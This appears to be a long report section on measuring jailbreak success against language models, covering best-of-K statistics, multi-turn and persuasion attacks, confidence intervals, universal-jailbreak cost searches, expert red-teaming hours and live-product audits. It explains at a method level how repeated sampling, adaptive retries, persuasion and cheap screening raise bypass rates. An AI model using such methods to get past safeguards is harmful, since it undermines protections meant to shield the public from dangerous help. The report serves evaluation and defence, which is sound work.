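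Nguyen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 50 more clearly forbidden requests and a normal temperature. None of the requests succeeded when they asked Llama 2 7B once, but with 100 attempts per request, the rubric judge found at least one bypass for 50% of them. One of the researchers read the responses and, without a formal standard for success, put the figure at about 42%. Keyword matching gave 100%, but some of the responses it counted were incoherent.

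A very small chance of success per attempt can produce both the 0% and the 50% result. If every request had a 0.7% chance of success on each attempt, a best-of-100 test would succeed on about half of the requests, while a single pass through the 50 requests would have no successes about 70% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by changing how many responses each attack was allowed. On Vicuna, another open model, an attack based on a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request. An attack that repeatedly rewrote the request succeeded on 64%, but it ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, for as many as 25 responses per request. When the researchers allowed both attacks up to five responses, the success rate of the fictional scenario rose to 66%, and that of rewriting, now limited to a single search, fell to 16%.

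Cutting the number of searches also left the rewriting attack with fewer starting points, so the response limit alone may not explain the fall in its success rate. The limit does not count the extra calls the attack made to a model to revise and check its prompts. For the fictional scenario, five attempts would have raised the rate to about 85% if every request had had a 32% chance of success on each attempt. The actual rate was 66%, which suggests that some requests were much harder than others.

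Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023, so their bypass rates are not evidence about the products on sale now. But the same arithmetic applies to any model whose answers are partly random.

Researchers who propose a new attack should compare it with unchanged requests, sent the same number of times under the same settings. If the attack succeeds at least once in 50 attempts for 60% of requests, and repeating the unchanged requests does so for 55%, most of the attack's success comes from repetition.

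### Counting conversations

When an attack takes a whole conversation, a tester can count turns, conversations or base requests. Suppose that a tester holds three conversations about each of 10 requests, that every conversation has eight turns, and that four conversations end in a bypass, spread over two requests. The same results give three rates:

- 1.7% by turn (4 of 240);
- 13% by conversation (4 of 30);
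- 20% by request (2 of 10).

The rate by turn is the least useful, since the early messages in a multi-turn attack often contain no forbidden request. The rate by conversation estimates how often one attempt works. The rate by request is a best-of-3 rate, which counts a request as a success if any of three attempts works.

Even the number of conversations can be unclear. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that can respond to each reply by continuing, rephrasing its last message, going back to an earlier point, starting again or stopping. Through a developer interface, the attacker can delete a refusal from the conversation and try a different message in its place. The final transcript shows one uninterrupted conversation, although the attacker may have needed five tries at the third turn. A tester who counts that transcript as one attempt reports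 a best-of-K rate as a one-shot rate.

To compare attacks fairly, Zhang and colleagues set equal limits on the number of turns, retries, messages to the model and strategies each attack may use. When they tested five published attacks on 159 requests, these limits changed the attacks' ranking, and some lost much of their advantage. Changing the judge also changed the ranking. They also found that using one fixed strategy repeatedly could work as well as more elaborate methods of inventing new ones.

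The formula for K attempts does not work for adaptive attacks, in which each attempt depends on the replies to earlier ones. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding, and the attacker learns enough from a refusal to raise the chance to 20% for each of the next four. The chance of at least one bypass in five attempts is then 61%, while the formula with p = 5% gives 23%.

Dependence can also make the formula's answer too high. If a prompt either always works or never does, sending it five times is no better than sending it once. The provider may suspend the account before the attacker reaches K attempts. Testers of an adaptive attack therefore have to measure the best-of-K rate directly, by running K complete attempts at each request. They should say whether the attacker could carry information from one attempt to the next.

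### Rates measured against a control

A bypass rate counts both the answers the attack caused and those the model would have given without it. To separate them, a tester needs a control condition that omits the attack and keeps everything else the same.

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test whether ordinary persuasion works on language models. The Wharton-led team asked three models for help making six regulated drugs or drug ingredients. For each of seven principles of persuasion, they wrote one prompt that used the principle and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that did not. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

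The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning on. A language model rated each response as a refusal, partial help or full help, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. Overall, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | Control | Persuasion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
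| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

The control column shows why each principle needed its own control. Each of the seven control prompts was a request to the same models for the same six substances, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. Changes in supposedly neutral wording made a 38-point difference, more than twice the average effect of persuasion. Without matched controls, a tester could have compared the persuasive prompt for social proof with the control for liking and reported a gain of 57 points.

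Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19, which is good evidence that persuasion had an effect. The 35.3% rate is not an estimate of how often the models help with drug requests in general, because the researchers chose the six substances from those that the models neither always refused nor always helped with in a pilot. This choice left room for the rate to move in either direction. Meincke and colleagues also warn against ranking the principles, because the effects depended heavily on how they had worded each one.

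The effect was weaker than in their preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), where persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1% over 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older model without a reasoning step. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, took the difference as a sign that newer models are harder to persuade. That is plausible, and in the later study the models' reasoning sometimes included remarks on the persuasion attempt. But the requests also changed: the earlier study included an easier one, insulting the user, so some of the drop in the effect from 39 percentage points to 16 may come from the harder requests.

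The magazine also wrote that a persuasive prompt more than doubled the odds of compliance. On the overall figures, the odds (the chance of compliance divided by the chance of non-compliance) rose by a factor of 1.9, while the compliance rate rose by a factor of only 1.45. The article's most striking example was a rise from 6% to 66% for one model, one substance and one principle. The average rise for that principle was 22 percentage points.

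### Confidence intervals

Even a perfectly fair test covers only a sample of the requests that people could make. A confidence interval shows how much the rate might have differed with another sample of the same kind. The usual calculation, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for tests with many questions, starts from the standard error:

**standard error = √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n)**

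The 95% confidence interval is the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If 5 of 50 requests succeed with one attempt each, the rate is 10%, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points, and the interval runs from 1.7% to 18.3%.

This formula relies on an approximation from the central limit theorem (CLT) that is poor for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 4.3% to 21.4% in this example.

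The usual formula fails completely when a test finds no bypasses. With 0 successes in 50, the standard error is zero, which would mean that the true rate is certainly 0%. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be before a clean result became implausible. If the true rate is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives:

**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%**

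After 0 successes in 50 requests, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the one-shot rate is below about 5.8%. (Software that reports a two-sided interval gives 7.1%, because it splits the 5% chance of error between the two ends.) When there are no successes, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of requests. A tester needs 299 requests without a success to bring it below 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it below 0.1%.

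The bound applies only to requests like those in the test, with one attempt at each. An attacker who makes more attempts can succeed much more often. If every request had a 5.8% chance of success per attempt, the best-of-20 rate would be 70%. A product that blocks all 50 test requests on the first attempt could therefore still fail on most of them after repeated attempts.

### Grouping repeated attempts

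Testers can make a rate look more certain than it is by treating repeated attempts at one request as separate requests. Each of the two imaginary models from the start of this section has a one-shot rate of 10% over 2,000 responses, from 20 attempts at each of 100 requests. Putting n = 2,000 into the formula gives a standard error of 0.67 percentage points for both.

That is correct for the model whose requests all have a 10% chance. For the other model, the 20 attempts at a request always have the same outcome, so the last 19 add no information. The test has only 100 independent observations, and the standard error is 3 points. The 95% interval is about 4% to 16% instead of 8.7% to 11.3%.

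Survey statisticians describe this problem with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to repeated questions:

**design effect = 1 + ρ × (attempts per request − 1)**

Here ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same request. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. For the 2,000 responses, that number is 2,000 when ρ is 0, about 190 when ρ is 0.5 (a design effect of 10.5), and 100 when ρ is 1 (a design effect of 20).

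Testers can avoid estimating ρ by averaging the attempts at each request first and then calculating the standard error from the n averages, as Miller recommends. Requests can also belong to larger groups, such as translations of one question or variations on one topic, and these need the same treatment. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that grouping made the standard error three times as large. The correction becomes unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum, and many jailbreak tests have no more requests than that.

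If all 126,000 conversations in the Wharton study were independent, the 16-point effect would have a margin of about half a point either way. That margin is reasonable for a statement about the three models, six substances and seven pairs of prompts tested. But a statement about drug requests in general would rest on a sample of six substances, and another 100,000 conversations about the same six would hardly reduce the uncertainty.

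Testers who want a more precise one-shot rate should therefore add requests before repeats. In an example from Miller, the questions' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second response to every question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. A best-of-K rate requires repeats, but each request still contributes only one yes or no. Nguyen and colleagues' best-of-100 rate of 50% came from 5,000 responses but only 50 requests, so its margin of error is about 14 points either way.

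Comparisons between models also have a margin of error. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting software for analysing such tests, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Sending both models the same requests can reduce the margin, because the tester can then compare results request by request. Suppose two models have bypass rates of 20% and 12% on 100 requests. If each faced a different set, the 8-point difference would have a margin of 10 points and could easily be due to chance. If they faced the same set and their results had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would shrink to about 7 points, and the difference would be statistically significant.

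### Predicting the rate after many more attempts

A company may want to know what happens after 1,000 attempts at each request when it can afford only 100. For any K up to the number of attempts it has made, it needs no prediction. If s of b attempts at a request succeeded, then:

**estimated chance of a bypass in K attempts = 1 − C(b − s, K) ÷ C(b, K)**

C(b, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts out of b, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 1 success in 5 attempts, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain only failures, so the estimated chance of a bypass in two attempts is 40%. Averaging this estimate over requests gives the best-of-K rate, so a tester who has made 100 attempts at each request can report the rate for every K from 1 to 100.

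Estimating the rate beyond 100 attempts is harder. The obvious method puts each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^K, which predicts that a request with no observed successes will never succeed. But a request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts and a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000.

Requests with a very small chance of success on each attempt largely determine the shape of the curve at high K. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why. For any single request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially as attempts are added. Averaged over many requests, it often shrinks much more slowly, following a power law, because the requests that still haven't succeeded are the ones with a very small chance per attempt.

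Some researchers have extrapolated this curve by fitting a straight line to its early part on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this method can predict success rates above 100%. The fitted points all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and the early part of the curve may not yet follow a power law.

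Kazdan's team and Feng's team both prefer to estimate how the chances vary between requests. They assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and they choose the parameters that best explain the observed counts. In Feng and colleagues' version, the prediction for N attempts from a test with n attempts is:

**predicted best-of-N rate = 1 − (1 − best-of-n rate) × (n ÷ N)^α**

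If the best-of-100 rate is 75% and α is 0.4, the predicted best-of-1,000 rate is 1 − 0.25 × 0.1^0.4, or 90%. A smaller α means more requests have a near-zero chance of success per attempt, so the curve rises more slowly. With α = 0.15, the prediction is 82%.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests to establish the true rates, then predicted the best-of-1,000 rate from 100 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method.

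That is a large improvement, but the test was favourable. The true best-of-1,000 rates were all between 72% and 100%, so the results do not show how well the method works for a product that withstands most attacks. The method also underestimated the true rate in 9 of the 12 combinations, by about 6 points at worst, which makes a product look safer than it is.

The beta distribution fitted the data acceptably in 9 of the 12 combinations. In the others, Feng and colleagues found signs of too many requests with chances of success near 0 or 1. This matters for well-protected products, whose guardrails may block certain requests every time. A beta distribution can't represent a group of requests that never succeed, so its predicted rate always climbs towards 100% as attempts increase. Suppose half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 10% of the time. The true best-of-1,000 rate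 is 50%, but the method would predict roughly 75% from 100 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted curve may not match the true one even with unlimited data.

Both methods also assume that each request's chance of success stays fixed and that attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues exclude adaptive jailbreaks. The predictions therefore apply to someone who repeats one kind of attack, and an attacker who learns from refusals could succeed more often.

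In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the related problem of predicting the worst result among many different prompts. For example, a company that tests 900 prompts before release might want to know how dangerous the worst of 90,000 will be. They estimate each prompt's chance of producing the harmful output, then extrapolate the trend among the ten highest. In tests with Claude models on dangerous chemicals and biological substances, forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases.

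With a tenfold margin of error either way, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. Such a forecast can still help a company decide whether a failure is likely to appear at all once millions of people use the product. Most of the forecasts measured the probability of a particular harmful text or keyword, which requires access to the model's word probabilities and is only a proxy for whether the model gave useful help. The method also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, so it cannot account for kinds of attack invented after the release.

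## Measuring the effort a bypass takes

With a skilled and patient attacker, a best-of-K rate can get so close to 100% that it no longer distinguishes one product from another. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an early example in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024). Its testers used basic attacks on four public models. When they made five attempts at each question, every model complied at least once for almost every question.

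Four models can all score near 100% without being equally well protected, since one may be bypassed in minutes and another only after days of work. Some testers therefore keep searching until they find a universal jailbreak, and report how many hours or dollars it took.

Percentages remain useful if the tester keeps the effort small. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, gives each model's chance of failing in one attempt. In November 2026, on requests for help with chemical weapons, the figures were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. A buyer can use these figures to compare the two models, but not to judge how long either would withstand someone who kept trying.

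### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what it costs to find a universal jailbreak for four leading models. The researchers, who work with FAR.AI, ran the tests through the companies' developer interfaces in June and July 2026.

The team began with 67 known techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a forbidden request on their own. The rest are 21 additions that strengthen an attack, 17 ways of changing the form of the text, and 6 fixed follow-up messages. The team rewrote most of the techniques because companies tend to block the exact wording of popular attacks. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

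The team then wrote 360 base requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half are technical requests whose answers would be dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and the other half openly state a harmful aim. Outside experts reviewed the technical half and agreed least about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps with industrial knowledge.

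As a control, the team sent each of the 360 requests ten times without an attack. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. Compliance without an attack therefore explains very little of the attacks' success.

To count as universal, a combination had to succeed on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Trying all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the team narrowed the field in three stages:

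1. Each combination faced 8 requests per domain and had to succeed on at least 4.
2. The survivors faced 24 different requests and had to succeed on at least 12.
3. Those that remained faced all 72 requests and had to succeed on at least 54.

The first stage saves a lot of money and rarely eliminates a combination that works well. A combination that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least 4 of 8 requests.

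A language model judged whether each response complied, whether it stayed on the subject, and how much harmful information it contained from a list written for that request. A response counted as a bypass only if it passed all three tests. On 600 responses that people had also labeled, the judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as bypasses and missed 23.6% of the real bypasses.

### What the search found

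| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is an average that pools all five domains, and the table counts a jailbreak in full if it was universal in at least one of them. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any model, so the technical results don't support FAR.AI's statement in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain.

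Expertise made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Raw counts understate the gap because the expert's list was half as long as the random one. The expert did not tailor the list to any model, and someone who did might have found more. On both models, the expert's attacks worked best in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert was mostly better at exploiting weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

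Filters probably explain much of Gemini's resistance to biological attacks. When the team sent plain requests with no attack, Google's interface blocked at least 97% of the biological ones before the model could answer, but no more than 3% in any other domain. But blocking at this stage can't fully explain the stronger models' resistance. OpenAI's interface blocked under 3% of plain chemical requests, yet GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every chemical attack, so its later layers must have stopped them.

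The absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge missed a third of the real bypasses in the human-labelled sample for that domain. If those misses were spread evenly across requests, an attack that worked on every biological request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses can't be that even, since the expert's list produced ten universal biological jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3. But they may well have left some successful attacks just short of the threshold.

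The judge's miss rate for the Claude and GPT models is unknown. The 600 labelled responses included 200 from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review none of those 200 was a real bypass.

### Turning a search into a price

The simplest way to price a universal jailbreak is to divide the cost of the search by the number of universal jailbreaks it finds. If testing one combination costs $2 on average, a tester who tries 1,000 combinations spends $2,000. If 20 of them prove universal, each one costs $100 on average.

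A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, of the expected cost of the first success:

**expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before a success**

Suppose that each attempt costs 5 cents. The attacker screens every combination on 8 requests, for 40 cents, and drops those that do badly. One in ten survives, and the attacker makes another 95 attempts with it, for $4.75, to confirm that it is reliable. The average cost is about 88 cents per combination screened. If one combination in 100 passes both tests, the attacker should expect to spend about $88 to find one. An attacker who skipped the screen and gave every combination the full 103 attempts would spend about $515.

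The team's results show the same effect. A universal chemical jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs an estimated $102 with screening and $719 without it. With screening, the estimates range from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 in the four domains where the random search succeeded, and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The full formula also raises the estimated effort when the successful combinations resemble one another. If ten jailbreaks are all versions of one trick, the model has one weakness, which the company might be able to fix with a single patch. This adjustment is a reasonable way to compare exposure, but it fits poorly with an attacker's expected effort, because someone who draws combinations at random from the same list will need just as many draws whether the successes are alike or not.

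The choice of formula can change which domain looks weakest. In its announcement, FAR.AI put the cost of bypassing Grok 4.5's guardrails in cybersecurity at $24 and treated that as the model's weakest domain, but in the fuller calculation cybersecurity is the most expensive of the four domains. The ranking of the models is more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their formula, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to bypass, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

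If a search finds no bypasses, the tester can't divide by the number of successes, but the 3 ÷ n bound still applies. After 1,000 failed combinations, it puts the share that work below about 3 in 1,000. An attacker would then need to try at least 333 combinations on average, which at $2 each would cost at least about $670. The true cost could be far higher, and perhaps no combination on the list works.

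A lower bound of this kind depends on how much the tester spent. If the same tester tried 10,000 combinations without success, the bound would rise to about $6,700, although the product had not changed. FAR.AI reports a bound of $14,200 for all twelve pairs of model and domain in which the random search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, so the bound cannot be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also a bound on average spending, so a lucky attacker could pay much less.

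### Hours of expert work

UK AISI measures effort in time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute's red team found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no guardrails.

Some products now take longer to bypass. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to bypass the first model's safeguards and more than 7 hours to bypass the second's, roughly 40 times as long. The two figures measure somewhat different things, because the expert only had to find and apply a public attack for the first model but had to invent a new one for the second.

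In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI's red team gave more of these times (Davies, 2025). One model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. Davies attributes the differences mainly to how much each company has invested in its defences. In a public competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack.

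Davies calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric", and a single search does give a very imprecise estimate of the average time. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in every hour of the search, one search that took 7 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from about 2 hours to more than 270. A tester could narrow that range by having several experts attack the same model, provided that each started without knowing what the others had found.

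UK AISI's hours also probably understate how long an equally skilled outsider would take. For the team's work on biological safeguards, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes of its defences, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its internal monitors. It also switched off some protections so that the team could test the others separately. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer.

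UK AISI has continued to break newer models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final version. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, writes that UK AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about, but UK AISI expected further work to find similar attacks.

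FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sets of results can be right, because OpenAI had patched the known attacks on GPT-5.6 before FAR.AI tested it, and FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which human experts routinely use. Even at $500 an hour, six hours of an expert's time costs $3,000, well below $14,200. FAR.AI's bound applies only to searching one list of attacks, and a different kind of search may be much cheaper.

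### Bounties and public challenges

A company can also invite outsiders to attack its product and pay those who succeed. Anthropic did this in 2024 with a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of input and output filters. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. By its estimate, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be a practical product.

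In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated total of 3,700 hours. Four got past all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The 3,700 hours are the total for all participants, an average of about 11 hours each, and do not measure how long the revised system takes to break. Many participants must have repeated each other's failures. They also differed in skill, and the total includes everyone who gave up early. The successful participant's hours would be closer to UK AISI's measure, but they would still describe the best of 339 people rather than a typical expert.

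Competitions do collect a great variety of attacks. Gray Swan has drawn the attacks for its own tests from 19 competitions, with 8.5 million conversations in all. Human attackers were worth the extra effort in 2024, when Li, Han and colleagues found in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that skilled people using multi-turn conversations succeeded far more often than automated attacks using single prompts.

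### How the price changes

FAR.AI's prices assume that the attacker already has its toolkit. Someone starting from nothing would have to collect the techniques, write the software and build a judge, and the $58 includes none of that labour. The calculation also leaves out suspended accounts, although a search like this one sends thousands of forbidden requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore describes the figures as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not a market price.

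Other omissions make the models look safer than they are. Besides adaptive attacks, Timm and colleagues left out multi-step tasks in which a model uses tools. FAR.AI therefore calls its standard a minimum. A model that fails it lacks defences its competitors already use, but passing doesn't certify a model as secure. The team also did not check whether the forbidden answers were correct, so the detailed answers produced by what it counts as a universal jailbreak may contain mistakes.

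Once someone has done the work of finding a jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort. *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI's report on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked on the new one without changes, and that attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. Automation can also reduce the effort of finding a jailbreak. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method of producing universal jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems.

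When a company fixes a jailbreak, bypassing the model takes more effort again, so a measurement of that effort can go out of date within weeks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. According to the news site Forkast, the US government disabled Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because of jailbreaks and lifted the controls on July 1. FAR.AI tested the model about two weeks later and found no jailbreaks.

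New models also change the comparison. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, but we can't express that difference in FAR.AI's dollars or UK AISI's hours without repeating their searches on the new model. In any case, an attacker who can choose between products would care most about the cheapest one to break, which in July was Grok 4.5.

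## The Stanford Internet Observatory approach to testing live products

Most of the tests described so far used a developer interface, and some had the company's help. Researchers who study abuse of social media often have neither, so they open an account, use the service as an ordinary user would, and record what it lets them do. With chatbots, this approach tests the finished product, but testers have much less control than in a laboratory.

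### The Observatory and its investigations

The Stanford Internet Observatory ran from 2019 to 2024 and studied the abuse of information technologies, mainly social media. Some of its later work dealt with generative AI. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) considers how propagandists might use language models. *How Spammers, Scammers and Creators Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) looks at people using AI-generated images to build an audience. The Observatory does not appear to have published a bypass rate for any language model, so "Observatory-style" testing is only a convenient name for a method borrowed from its research on platforms.

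Thiel, DiResta and Stamos (2023) used that method to investigate Instagram and Twitter in *Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM* (child sexual abuse material). They explained their work in the Stanford Law School podcast episode *An Investigation into Self-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material Networks on Social Media*. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter had found search terms that seemed to advertise sexual images that minors were selling of themselves, and wanted the Observatory to check. Using only public data, the team searched for the terms, traced which accounts followed which, and identified more than 500 accounts advertising such material.

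The team's software compared images on Twitter with a database of known abuse images and found matches that Twitter's own scanning should have blocked. The researchers told Twitter, which fixed the fault. After they published, Meta discovered that part of Instagram's system for handling reports of child abuse had also broken.

Meta responded to the findings by saying that users saw child exploitation in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the posts they viewed. Stamos objected that such figures make sense for hate speech, where the aim is to keep content away from people who don't want to see it. Here, buyers and sellers were looking for each other, so what a random user saw hardly mattered. The same objection would apply if a chatbot company divided the number of forbidden answers by the total number of conversations. The result would be tiny because most people never ask for anything forbidden.

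The Stanford Internet Observatory's *An update on the SG-CSAM ecosystem* describes a smaller retest that the team ran later in 2023. Instagram now blocked some searches that had previously produced only a warning, but one blocked term worked again after a trivial change. The team found 162 likely sellers on Instagram and 81 on Twitter. These numbers don't show that the network had shrunk, because the team collected most of the data in a week, while data collection for the original study took months. Twitter had also closed the data access that academics relied on, so the team could no longer check whether the image scanning worked.

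### The method step by step

A chatbot test modeled on this approach has seven steps. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) followed several of them in *Online Harms AI Audit*, a Canadian study of four chatbots.

1. Choose the harms from a law or a published policy. The results then bear on a rule that somebody has to enforce, which is often untrue of a benchmark assembled from many rulebooks. But laws describe harms broadly and testers have to invent the specific requests, so two teams working from the same law can produce tests of very different difficulty.

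2. Build personas, which are invented users with an age, a location and a motive. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, for example, used accounts that posed as 13-year-olds. Some guardrails depend on the account: as Steel and colleagues describe, ChatGPT applies restricted settings to users it predicts are under 18. A benchmark run through a developer interface would miss these. However, outsiders don't know how common each kind of user is, so an average over personas is not a rate for the public.

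3. Use the public product without the company's help. Testers then face the same filters and hidden instructions as customers do, and the company has no chance to prepare. In exchange, they lose control over the model version, the randomness of its answers and often its memory of earlier chats. They usually can't tell which layer produced a refusal.

4. Follow a script that fixes the opening message, the maximum number of turns and the points at which to press harder. A whole conversation can expose failures that a single prompt would miss, such as a chatbot that offers a helpline and then gives the harmful answer anyway. A script that adapts to the replies will produce a different conversation each time. Fixed wording is easier to repeat, but it gives up where a real user would rephrase.

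5. Have specialists code the responses. Someone who studies extremism or eating disorders can recognise coded language and dangerous advice that an automated judge might miss. The cost of their time keeps samples small.

6. Notify the company. It can repair the fault, and may find causes that outsiders could not see, as Meta did. Once it has made repairs, though, nobody can reproduce the original rate.

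7. Publish the results and the method. This gives the public evidence that the company did not select. Publishing the exact prompts makes the test easier to check, but it also lets companies train their models to pass and lets other people copy the attacks.

### Legal limits on testing

Testers can't examine some harms this way. If a chatbot produced sexual material about a child during a test, the testers would have caused illegal content to be created and might be holding a copy of it.

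The Observatory took precautions against this even when it was only observing. Its software discarded the images it checked on Twitter, and for the retest the team set its browser not to load the site's pictures or video. The Observatory also studied AI-generated abuse imagery by examining training data rather than prompting a model. Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, reports that it found more than 1,000 instances of verified abuse imagery in a dataset used to train image generators. This is evidence of where a model's abilities might come from, but it can't be used to measure how often the guardrails fail.

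Steel and colleagues left child sexual abuse material out of their audit for legal and ethical reasons, although Canadian lawmakers rank it among the most urgent harms. They tested requests about intimate images made without consent, but only asked the chatbots for help finding and using the tools that make them. An overall bypass rate from such an audit is no evidence of how often guardrails fail in the categories the audit leaves out.

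Terms of service restrict testers too. People who sell illegal material can ignore them, but Stamos pointed out that researchers at a university with lawyers and an ethics board have to be careful. A rigorous audit would use a new account for every conversation so that the product could not draw on earlier ones. Steel and colleagues considered this impractical, because companies make it hard to open accounts in bulk and doing so might break their terms. Without legal protection for testers, such rules can determine the design of a study.

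### The Canadian audit

Steel, Owen and Bridgman work at McGill University, where the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a separate organisation from Stanford's, published the audit in June 2026. They took their harms from Bill C-34, which would place legal duties on chatbot companies in Canada. The six categories they tested were:

- intimate images made or shared without consent;
- bullying of children;
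- encouraging children to harm themselves;
- hatred;
- incitement to violence;
- terrorism and violent extremism.

The team derived ten target behaviours from these categories, and each behaviour works like a base request. Three concern terrorism and one concerns bullying, so terrorism counts three times as much as bullying in the overall rate. In each conversation, an attacking model opened with a harmless subject and moved towards the target over at most 20 turns. It could not go back and retry a message.

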